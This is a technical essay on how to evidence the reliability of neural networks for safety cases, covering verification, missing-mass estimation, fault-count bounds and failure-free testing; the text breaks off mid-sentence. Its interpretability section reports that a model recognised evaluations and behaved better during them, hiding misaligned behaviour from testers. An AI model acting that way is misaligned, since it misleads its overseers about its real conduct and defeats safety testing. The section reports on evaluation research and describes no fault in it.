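Many of the image properties concern local robustness, which is resilience around one test image plus the requirement that the answer is correct. The region contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most ε, so a proof rules out adversarial examples within that region.

For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and ε = 2/255, each of the 3,072 numbers can take up to five values, so the region contains up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, images. That is too many to test individually, yet hardly any image from a working camera will fall inside the region. Suppose a camera photographs the same motionless scene twice, and sensor noise moves each number by more than two steps with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance that the second photograph stays inside the region around the first is 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.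 A photograph of a different scene would be much further away. Proofs around ten thousand test images would therefore cover practically none of the images from the next journey.

Regions based on physical changes make more sense for a vehicle, but the provable ones can be just as small. One set of competition instances allows the camera to turn by about 0.00025 degrees or move by about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a train at 100 km/h travels in less than half a microsecond. The winner proved 93 of these 100 instances.

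Proofs can cover far more when a network has only a few inputs. Another set of instances covers control systems with two to six state variables, such as positions and speeds. The property has to hold over the entire bounded range of states, and three tools solved all 12 instances.

Researchers have tried to extend such proofs to camera images by attaching an image generator to the network. In one example, the network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The combined network has just four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 instances, proving 59 and refuting one. The 59 proofs hold for the images the generator can produce, and somebody still has to show that these resemble the real camera's images.

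Local proofs can still provide statistical evidence. If the test images are a random sample from the operational profile, the proportion with a proof estimates how often the network will receive an image that it classifies correctly along with all its close neighbours. Each test image counts once in this estimate, however many neighbours its proof covers.

### Counting the unsafe inputs

A counterexample shows that the region contains at least one dangerous input, but not how many it contains. Some methods therefore measure how much of the region is unsafe.

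In the small network with the limit lowered to 0.8, y exceeds the limit when x is above 0.8 or below −0.8. These two intervals cover 0.4 of the region's total length of 2, so exactly 20% of the region is unsafe. Calculating the exact unsafe share for a larger network requires working through every combination of neuron states that can occur. This is at least as hard as verification, because knowing the exact share includes knowing whether it is zero. One competition tool, NNV, can construct the complete set of counterexamples for some networks.

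Approximate methods need less computation. A verifier can divide the region into pieces and label each one safe, unsafe or undecided. With pieces of length 0.125, the small network is certainly unsafe when |x| is above 0.875, and undecided when |x| is between 0.75 and 0.875. The unsafe share of the region lies between 12.5% and 25%, and smaller pieces would narrow this range. The bounds are certain, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of 3,072 inputs already gives 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

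The other approach is random sampling. A thousand random values of x would typically include about 200 unsafe ones, and the estimate would usually be within 2.5 percentage points of the truth. Sampling works equally well with thousands of input variables, but it gives a statistical result and easily misses a small unsafe set. If one in 100,000 possible inputs is unsafe, a sample of a thousand has a 99% chance of containing none. NNV also offers a statistical method for networks too large for its proofs, which its developers say provides only probabilistic guarantees.

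The failure probability per demand can differ from all of these figures because it depends on how often each input occurs. The 20% comes from counting all values of x as equally likely. If x exceeds 0.8 only once in a million demands, the failure probability is one in a million. For images the difference is extreme, because nearly all the images in a region are copies of one photograph with different noise patterns, and the count does not depend on how often the camera captures that scene.

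### What a correct proof leaves out

Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer on the train rounds its results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce slightly different outputs. Ladner and colleagues had to choose one software version as the reference for checking counterexamples, and they acknowledge that an input very close to the limit may still pass or fail depending on numerical details. A developer can prove the property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error, or use a verifier that accounts for rounding, as the competition tool PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. The proof also has to use the weights that will run on the train, because rounding them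 later to save memory produces a different network.

A proof also covers only the property that developers have specified. Bollig (2026) notes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that if we could define mathematically which pictures show a dog, we would probably not need the network. Developers prove robustness instead because they can define it. Rueß and Burton call the resulting difference between intended and specified behaviour the semantic gap.

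The competition included a simplified object detector. The property requires at least one of the network's boxes to keep identifying the object with enough confidence when the image changes slightly. The winner proved this for 66 of 72 instances. The proofs cover only the network's raw output, not mistakes in later software that merges or discards boxes.

The proof gives no information about inputs outside the region. The network's confidence may not reveal that an input lies outside it, since Houben and colleagues report that image classifiers often give highly confident answers on inputs unlike their training data. A separate program could compare each camera image with the proved regions and stop the train if the image was in none of them, but if the regions were as small as those around test images, the train would never move.

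### Inspecting the inside of a network

Interpretability research, unlike proof, studies what the numbers inside a network represent and how they produce its answers. An engineer who could see in those numbers that the bear classifier relied on snow could find the fault without testing a photograph of a bear on grass.

A complete account of this kind would give a reviewer something close to readable source code. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, long worked towards one by breaking models into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that a full account had proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*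 (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Because two of the best-equipped groups in the field no longer make complete understanding their main aim, a safety case should not assume that it will be available in time.

Lindsey reports better progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses them in monitors for its deployed models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The need for them is growing because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the written text misses more.

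Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that lists the concepts a language model represents at its intermediate layers. The tool averages measurements from many positions in a text, and some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average. Their improved version learns to discard the worst measurements and then filters out spurious words. An investigator can follow up on what such a tool finds, but if it finds nothing concerning, that is weak evidence that the model contains nothing concerning.

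Inspection can also reveal that a test result is misleading. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions. The measured rate unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Lindsey's team identified a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. A safety case that used the 0% figure would therefore have been wrong, but 8% is not a reliable estimate of the rate in service either, because the subtraction only partly removed the effect.

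Inspecting an image network can help to plan its tests. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) analyse the layers of an obstacle-detection network to divide its possible input images into classes. They then estimate the error probability from statistical tests on those classes, since the internal analysis alone does not give a failure probability.

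### Proved, refuted or undecided

When a verifier's time runs out, the developer has one of three results for each region. Ladner and colleagues report an experiment in which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image to check local robustness with ε = 2/255 on 10,000 test images. The network had been trained specifically to make proofs easier.

The verifier proved the property for 66.04% of the images. The network makes no mistakes within the regions these proofs cover, provided the verifier is sound, the labels are correct and rounding does not change the answer.

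The property is false for about 27.4% of the images. The network misclassified 16.46% of the images before any change, and for the other 11%, approximately, it classified the original correctly but misclassified at least one neighbour. The developer knows that each of these regions contains at least one failure, but not how often such an input would occur in service.

The remaining 6.58% were undecided. A wider version of the same network was slightly more accurate on unaltered images, but its undecided share was higher, at 14.33%. An undecided region may be safe or contain many failures, and a risk estimate has to allow for both. If developers counted undecided regions as safe, they could improve their reported results by giving the verifier less time.

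## How undetected faults add up, and how to estimate those never seen

A short calculation can describe how the total probability of a network's undetected faults falls with testing. Testers can also estimate this total from test records without knowing what the faults are.

### The sum of what remains

A failure class is a set of inputs on which the network fails for the same reason, and it counts as one fault. Grey tarpaulins at dusk might be one class and people in white coats on snow another. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the probability that the next demand falls into each class under the operational profile. If the classes do not overlap, the failure probability per demand is p₁ + p₂ + …

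Suppose a tester draws n demands at random from the operational profile, and the developer removes every fault that causes a failure. A single demand misses a class of probability p with probability 1 − p, so all n demands miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A fault that survives adds p to the future failure probability, and a fault that the tester finds adds nothing. On average, each fault therefore contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ, and the whole network has

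expected failure probability after n tests = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

This assumes that the tester recognises every failure, that each repair removes the whole class, and that no repair creates a new fault, which retraining cannot guarantee.

Two hypothetical networks each fail on one demand in a thousand. The first has a single fault with a probability of 0.001, and the chance that this fault goes undetected in 100,000 tests is less than 10⁻⁴³. The second has 1,000 faults, each with a probability of one in a million. Each of these has about a 0.905 chance of going undetected in the same number of tests, so the tester should find about 95 of them. Repairing those 95 removes less than a tenth of the risk and leaves a failure probability of about 0.0009.

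### The worst case for N faults

Nobody knows the probabilities of undiscovered faults, but the formula limits how much harm each can do. A common fault contributes little after many tests because the tester has almost certainly found it. A very rare fault contributes little because it hardly ever causes a failure. The worst fault lies in between, where the derivative of p(1 − p)ⁿ is zero:

(1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0, which gives p = 1/(n + 1).

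At this value, p(1 − p)ⁿ is slightly less than 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. N faults therefore leave an expected failure probability below N/(en). After 100,000 tests, the limit is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ for one fault and 0.0037 for 1,000 faults. The second network's expected failure probability is about a quarter of that limit, because each of its faults has a tenth of the worst-case probability.

Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* derives the bound for software in continuous use as N/(et) failures per hour after t hours. Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002) shows that it also holds for separate tests. A developer who can estimate N at release can bound the reliability at any later time without having seen a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with data from an earlier experiment on three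 programs with 31 distinct faults in total. Most of the observed times to failure were longer than the minimum implied by the bound.

The bound is pessimistic when faults differ in size, since it assumes that all N have the worst possible probability at once. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the failure rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude on a logarithmic scale, the bound is about 4.2 times too high. Earlier research had suggested that the rates of software faults follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Bishop and Bloomfield used that assumption to obtain a less pessimistic bound in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*.

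Bishop and Bloomfield's bound could also be too optimistic for a trained network. A programmer can often correct a mistake after seeing one failure, but a developer may need many pictures of tarpaulins to retrain the network to detect them. If each fault has to cause d failures before the developer can remove it, the bound becomes d times as large. With d = 50, the bound for 1,000 faults after 100,000 tests rises from 0.0037 to 0.18.

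Bishop adjusts the bound for a change in the operational profile by comparing how often each piece of code runs in testing and in service. In one of his examples, 99% of test runs take one branch of a program and 1% take another of equal length. If the program uses both branches equally in service, the bound rises about 17-fold. The adjustment doesn't work for a neural network, because nearly every image runs all the code.

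### What counts as one fault in a network

Engineers can estimate N for an ordinary program from its number of lines of code. A network has no obvious equivalent to lines of code. Counting weights would not help, because a mistake such as recognising bears by the snow behind them can involve many weights, and each weight can contribute to many mistakes.

The bound becomes useless if every image the network gets wrong counts as a separate fault. After 100,000 tests, N/(en) exceeds 1 once N is above about 272,000, and a network could easily fail on more images than that. Bishop and Bloomfield consider the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely small faults, in which testing and repair leave the failure rate unchanged.

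It is more sensible to count as one fault the set of inputs that one repair would correct, but the developer can learn the size of that set only by making the repair and testing again. Beforehand, an assessor can say only that if the network has at most 1,000 such faults, the expected failure probability after 100,000 tests and all the repairs is below 0.0037. The safety case would need a separate argument for the limit of 1,000.

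### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if its rare classes together hold a large share of the probability. Suppose a third network has one fault of probability 2 × 10⁻⁴, ten of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred of 2 × 10⁻⁶, a thousand of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and ten thousand of 2 × 10⁻⁸. Each of the five groups contributes 0.0002, so this network also starts with a failure probability of 0.001. The table shows the expected number of failures per million demands after the developer has repaired every fault found.

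| Random tests | One fault of 0.001 | 1,000 faults of one in a million | 11,111 faults of five sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 368 | 999 | 959 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 990 | 786 |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 905 | 586 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 368 | 387 |
| 10,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.05 | 191 |

Each tenfold increase in testing lowers the third network's failure rate by only about 200 per million. The third network looks better than the second after 100,000 tests but is far worse after ten million, when about a thousand of its more common faults are gone but most of the rarest remain.

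Mathematicians often describe heavy tails with a power law, in which the number of classes with a probability above x grows in proportion to x^(−α) as x gets smaller, for some α between 0 and 1. The probability remaining after n tests then falls roughly in proportion to n^(α−1). Running a hundred times as many tests reduces it by 90% if α is 0.5, but by only 37% if α is 0.9.

### Estimating the faults that have never appeared

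The missing mass is the total probability, under the operational profile, of all classes that have not yet appeared in a sample of size n. If class i has probability pᵢ, the expected missing mass is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Good–Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in 1953, requires neither the probabilities nor the number of classes. It estimates the missing mass by dividing the number of classes that appear exactly once in the sample by n.

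A class of probability p appears exactly once in n draws with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over all classes and dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws. The estimate for n draws is therefore slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n.

To apply the method to failures, a tester can treat all correct answers as one large class. Without repairs, each of the three networks would fail about 100 times in 100,000 tests, so a tester could not distinguish them by failure count. But in the first network all the failures would have the same cause, so no class would appear exactly once and the estimate would be zero. In the second, about 90 classes would appear once, giving an estimate of 0.0009, and in the third about 59 would, giving 0.00059. These estimates agree with the table.

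The network has to stay unchanged until the tester has finished the sample. If the developer repaired each fault at its first failure, every fault found would count as a class seen once.

The tester also has to decide which failures count as the same fault. If a missed tarpaulin and a missed plastic sheet are treated as one fault, that class has appeared twice, and the estimate falls. Treating every misclassified image as its own class gives 100 classes that appeared once and an estimate of 0.001, the full failure rate. That would be correct if each repair fixed only one image.

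*Good-Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) estimates the chance that the next case will be close to one seen exactly once. The method sets aside each case in turn and checks whether it is close to one that occurs exactly once among the rest. Cases count as similar when they are close enough, so groups of similar cases can overlap. Yi proved that this overlap increases the worst-case error by at most a constant factor. For 100,000 cases, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.015. The tester must define "close" before looking at the data, and the theorem does not cover cases that resemble nothing in the sample.

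### How uncertain the estimate is

McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, gave a confidence bound that holds for every distribution. If M is the missing mass and G the Good–Turing estimate, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

M ≤ G + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/n).

For 100,000 samples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the added margin is 4.56 × √(4.09/100,000), or about 0.029. Even if no class appeared exactly once, an assessor could conclude only that the missing mass is at most 2.9%.

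This is far from a railway's safety target. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that their detector meets an obstacle or degraded images twice a day. To stay within 10⁻⁷ failures per hour at that rate, a network working alone could fail on at most about 1.2 demands in a million. The margin is about 24,000 times that limit. It shrinks only with the square root of n, so reducing it to the limit would take about 6 × 10¹³ samples.

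Later mathematicians improved the constants. The inequalities collected in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which applies missing mass to language models, reduce the margin for 100,000 samples to about 0.015. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that there is a limit to how accurate any method can be. For the least favourable distribution, the expected squared error of Good–Turing is about 0.61/n, and every estimator has a worst-case expected squared error of at least 4/(27n). For 100,000 samples, these correspond to typical errors of 0.0025 and 0.0012.

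Such guarantees must hold even when rare classes have most of the probability. If a network seldom fails, an assessor can get a tighter bound by counting failures, because the undiscovered failure classes cannot be more probable than all the failure classes together. A hundred failures in 100,000 random tests imply, with 95% confidence, a total failure probability below about 0.0012. This is well under 0.029, so McAllester and Schapire's bound adds nothing here. The Good–Turing estimate still helps the developer predict how much of the failure probability will remain after all the known faults are removed.

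An estimate with a small absolute error can still have a large relative error. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass approaches 1 only under assumptions about the distribution. With 100,000 tests, the estimate is always a multiple of 10⁻⁵, so the target of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ lies between zero and the smallest nonzero estimate. The true missing mass can therefore be several times the target even when the estimate is zero.

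### Blind-spot mass

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extended the idea from situations absent from a data set to those with too few examples. It defines blind-spot mass as the total probability of all situations that occur fewer than τ times in the data, which is the missing mass when τ = 1. The classes here are operating situations, in which the network may or may not fail.

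Pal and colleagues examined 1,674 short recordings from motion sensors worn by people doing 12 activities, such as walking, climbing stairs and falling. They also examined 275 hospital admissions from a public database, grouped by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. With τ = 5, the blind-spot mass was 0.949 in both datasets. They take this agreement as evidence that about 95% of real use falls in poorly covered situations, whatever the field.

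The blind-spot mass depends heavily on how finely the data is divided into classes. The motion-sensor classes split each activity by small differences in the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. With only the 12 activities as classes, at most 48 recordings could have been in classes with fewer than five examples, so the blind-spot mass could not have exceeded 2.9%. In a third data set, with 1,533 recordings of two people, adding tilt and then intensity increased the number of classes from 14 to 44 and then 78. By the same arithmetic, this raises the highest possible blind-spot mass at τ = 5 from 3.7% to 20%. Because the choice of classes can change the result this much, the match between the sensor and hospital results is weak evidence of a general law.

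Pal and colleagues calculated the published figures by using each situation's observed share of the data as its probability, not by Good–Turing estimation, although the paper presents the measure in those terms. For the hospital data, 0.949 is the share of admissions (261 of 275) with a diagnosis code that occurred fewer than five times. A situation with no examples has an observed share of zero, so with τ = 1 this calculation always gives zero, however much is missing.

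A high blind-spot mass also does not imply a high failure probability. Pal and colleagues split overall accuracy into the part from well-covered situations and the part from the rest. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and the blind-spot mass is 0.95, the well-covered situations can supply at most 5 of those 90 percentage points. The classifier must therefore be right at least 89% of the time in the "blind" situations. Many of these presumably resemble common situations closely enough for the classifier to handle them correctly.

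A classifier can score well overall and still perform poorly on unseen cases. Roos, Grünwald and colleagues show that the error on cases absent from the training data may differ significantly from the measured error, even with a large sample. They use the missing mass to bound the difference. If 5% of demands are of an unseen kind and the classifier errs on 1% of all demands, its error rate on the unseen kind could be as high as 20%.

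### Why a search for faults distorts the estimate

Fuzzing tests software by running it on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and looking for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing like an ecologist's survey, with each distinct program behaviour as a species. If a week of fuzzing finds no vulnerability, testers can still use the number of behaviours seen exactly once to estimate how likely the next input is to reveal a new behaviour.

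This works if the fuzzer draws all its inputs from the same distribution, but many modern fuzzers use earlier results to choose new inputs. A greybox fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and tries variations of it. Suppose a program crashes only when two particular bytes both have the right value. A random input has a one in 65,536 chance of causing the crash. Once the fuzzer has kept an input with the first byte right, a random change to the second byte has a one in 256 chance, but the record of earlier tests still reflects the smaller chance.

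*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* calls this adaptive bias and finds that estimators designed for purely random fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk. An engineer who stops fuzzing when the estimate falls below the permitted level might have needed to continue for orders of magnitude longer. The bias also affects estimates of how much code a fuzzer could eventually reach, and Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues say it still prevents those estimates from being accurate.

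The same thing can happen with a network. Suppose 10,000 random tests reveal 20 failure classes that appear once each, which gives an estimated missing mass of 0.002. The tester then adds 90,000 variations of one familiar failure to the record. This removes at most one class from the 20 seen once but raises the number of tests to 100,000, so the estimate falls to about 0.0002. The tester has learned nothing about other failure classes, and the true missing mass has not changed.

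A developer who searches for faults has to leave the results of that search out of the estimate, and needs a fresh random sample after each change to the network.

### The coupon-collector test

Gleirscher and colleagues proposed a test to show that no class of obstacle is missing from a network's repertoire. It takes its name from a puzzle about how many packets a collector must buy to get every coupon in a set. With ten equally likely coupons, the average is about 29. For classes with probabilities p₁ to p_ℓ, the expected number of draws is

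E(X) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × … × (1 − e^(−p_ℓx))] dx.

The test has five steps:

1. Use the network's internal calculations to divide the images that it classifies as obstacles into equivalence classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without changing the network's output along the way.
2. Draw random obstacle images from a large database until every class has appeared. This is one verification run. If many images fit no class, retrain the network and start again.
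3. Repeat the runs to find out how many images are almost always enough to cover all the classes.
4. Suppose that the runs have missed a class of probability p_u. Scale down the other probabilities to make room for it, and calculate how many runs would almost certainly have found it.
5. Carry out that many runs. If no such class appears, conclude with the stated confidence that the list is complete.

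The conclusion can apply only to missed classes with a probability of at least p_u, since a rarer one could easily have escaped.

Peleska and colleagues worked through a fuller version with invented numbers, because no public data set of real railway obstacles was available. They assumed ten types of obstacle with at most two on the track at once, which makes 55 combinations. Each combination had three classes of missed obstacles and three of false alarms, for a total of 165 classes of each. Missed obstacles and false alarms each made up 2% of images, spread evenly across their classes, so every class had a probability of about 0.00012. The formula gave an average of 52,617 images to cover all the classes, and in simulations 90,000 were always enough. Five batches of 90,000 images, 450,000 in all, produced an estimated miss rate of 0.020 with a margin of 0.0008 at 99.9% confidence.

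They then added a hypothetical unknown class to the simulation. With a probability of 10⁻⁴, it appeared in every batch. At 10⁻⁵, it was absent from one of the five batches, and they concluded that any class the tests had overlooked must have a probability of 10⁻⁵ or less. Confidence in that conclusion depends on how often the class would be absent from all five batches. At 10⁻⁵ this happens about 1.1% of the time, so the conclusion holds with about 99% confidence, slightly less than the 99.9% used for the miss rate. The same reasoning limits the total probability of all unknown classes, because a tester would notice an image from any of them.

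The known classes of missed obstacles add up to 0.02, two thousand times the limit for the unknown ones. Peleska and colleagues accept even 0.04 because their design combines several channels that they assume fail independently. Unknown classes hardly matter for a network this inaccurate, but they would if nearly all its known faults were removed.

### Whether the test saves any images

Gleirscher and colleagues rejected plain random sampling because small error probabilities require very large samples. They cite an estimate that confirming a probability of 10⁻¹² would take about 10¹³ images. Their own test has the same difficulty. The chance that n random images include at least one from a class of probability p is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to reach 95%, n has to be about 3/p:

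| Probability of the missed class | Images needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 million |
| 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10¹² |

A plain test without failures needs the same number of images to support the same limit, because knowing the other classes doesn't make an image from the missed class any more likely to turn up. In the first version of the test, the two methods also count the same events. All the known classes in that version consist of obstacles that the network detects, so an obstacle image that fits none of them is one the network has missed, and a plain test would record it as a failure.

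In the fuller version, Peleska and colleagues do not claim that their batch method saves images. They estimate that plain sampling needs about 368,000 images, against 450,000 for their method. These figures understate the difference, because the first assumes a miss rate of 0.04 and the second a rate of 0.02. By their own formula, plain sampling at 0.02 needs only about 188,000 images for a margin of 0.001. With all 450,000 images, its margin would be about 0.00065. The batch method's margin of 0.0008 also relied on five batches that happened to agree unusually well. The normal variation between random batches of 90,000 images would give a margin of about 0.0015.

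Peleska and colleagues justify the extra effort on grounds of trust. They argue that nobody can show from a plain test that the images exercised all the relevant parts of the network, or that images which look different to a person are independent samples for the network. Covering every class provides evidence that the test reached each region the analysis identified, and it helps developers locate failures. But if the database contains no obstacles under snow, a tester can cover every known class many times without testing one.

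A real network may also have more or fewer than the assumed three classes per combination, which could considerably change the amount of testing needed. The rarest class largely determines batch size. If the analysis found a class with a probability of one in a million, each batch would need about three million images for a 95% chance of including it.

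## What a record of tests without failure allows one to claim

A network that passes every test in a random sample may still have faults, but its failure probability is likely to be small. The more tests it passes, the smaller the failure probability an assessor can claim.

### The rule of three

Let p be the failure probability per demand. If the tests are independent draws from the operational profile, the network passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A network with p = 0.001 has just under a 5% chance of passing 2,995 tests, and a worse network has a smaller chance. An assessor who sees 2,995 tests without a failure can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.001.

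For any n, the limit is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a system that passes n tests without failure can be claimed, with 95% confidence, to have a probability of failure per demand of at most 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a system that handles 4,602 demands without failure, which supports a claim of at most 0.001 with 99% confidence. They require that each test case be as likely in the test as in real use and that the tester recognise every failure.

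If the network fails k times in n tests, the assessor finds the failure probability p at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 5%. For one failure, this means solving (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, which gives a p of about 4.74/n.

| Failures in n tests | Upper limit on p (95% confidence) | Tests needed to claim one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 63,000 |
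| 3 | 7.75/n | 77,500 |
| 10 | 16.96/n | 169,600 |

The tester has to choose the number of tests, n, in advance. Suppose a tester plans 30,000 tests but extends them to 47,400 if one failure occurs. A network with a failure probability of p = 0.0001 per test then has two chances to pass, and its probability of acceptance rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is, not the probability that p is below the limit. That probability depends on what the assessor believed before the tests. An assessor who initially treated every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely would reach almost the same limit. On that assumption, the chance of passing all of m further tests after passing n is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). A network that has passed 100,000 tests therefore has only about an even chance of passing all of the next 100,000.

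### Very low failure rates

For a system in continuous use, the rule gives a limit of 3/t failures per hour after t hours without failure.

| Target | Hours without failure | Time with one system | Time with 1,000 systems | Time with one system if it fails once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours | 5.4 years |
| One in ten million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years | 5,400 years |
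| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years | 540,000 years |

The middle row shows the freight detector's tolerable hazard rate. A thousand trains would accumulate the required hours in a few years, as long as they encountered different situations, but the railway would be running them before it knew whether they were safe.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With ten copies tested at once, the first failure would take about 114,000 years to appear on average.

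One possible shortcut is a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs and extends it to predict the rate after further repairs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

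Redundancy does not avoid the problem either. Suppose separate teams write three versions of a program, the system follows the majority, and each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But if two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept weaker requirements or give up trying to establish such low failure rates by experiment.

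They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can process test inputs quickly. The freight detector may be one, since it receives about two demands a day. Its limit of about 1.2 failures per million demands requires 2.5 million tests without failure. With one image per demand and a tenth of a second per image, a computer could run them in three days. The difficulty would be obtaining 2.5 million independent, correctly labelled images that represent the railway's lines.

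Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They examined statistical testing, growth models, models of redundancy and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these supported stronger claims, but the claims often fell short of real requirements by several orders of magnitude. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. They also noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, which made it more important to ask whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers could be trusted.

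According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates.

### Miles driven without a death

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule of three to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance that self-driving cars would have to cover without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues review the calculation in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) and report that Waymo, the best-known developer, had by then driven just over 20 million autonomous miles.

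Waymo has since reported over 270 million fully autonomous miles in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026. Its safety data show 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. By the table above, three events give an upper limit of 7.75, about 13% of the human benchmark. The mileage therefore supports a strong claim about serious crashes, although this calculation ignores any error in the benchmark.

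The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three fatal events in 271 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's distance applies only if there are no fatal events, and Waymo's category of "serious injury or worse" does not separate deaths from injuries. One fatal event would raise the required distance to 435 million miles, and two to 578 million.

The comparison also involves different roads, because the 2013 rate covers the whole country while Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Developers usually update their cars' software while the miles accumulate, so the record may cover more than one version of the system.

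### Adding what the assessor already believes

The rule of three does not account for what the assessor knew before the tests. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes the assessor's beliefs about p, and updates it with the test results. An assessor can seldom justify a complete distribution, and when the tests produce few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's shape. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only the beliefs they can justify and adopts the most pessimistic conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

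Bishop and colleagues introduced the method after a dispute over Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The software in its main protection system was allowed at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. The regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000, partly because a simpler backup system could support a stronger claim. Some of those involved seemed to think that being fairly confident in the stricter figure let them treat the weaker one as certain. Bishop and colleagues wanted to know when such reasoning was valid.

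Suppose the assessor has prior confidence t that p is at most e, and wants to claim that p is at most b, where b is larger than e. After n clean tests, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each possible value of p by (1 − p)ⁿ. The worst prior consistent with the assessor's belief has two parts:

- All of the probability t lies at p = e. Among the values the belief allows, this one is the least likely to produce a clean record, so it gains the least from one.
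- The remaining 1 − t lies just above b. The claim is false there, but the network still has the best chance that a bad network can have of passing the tests. Any probability between e and b would make the claim more likely to be true.

The lowest confidence the assessor can have in the claim is therefore

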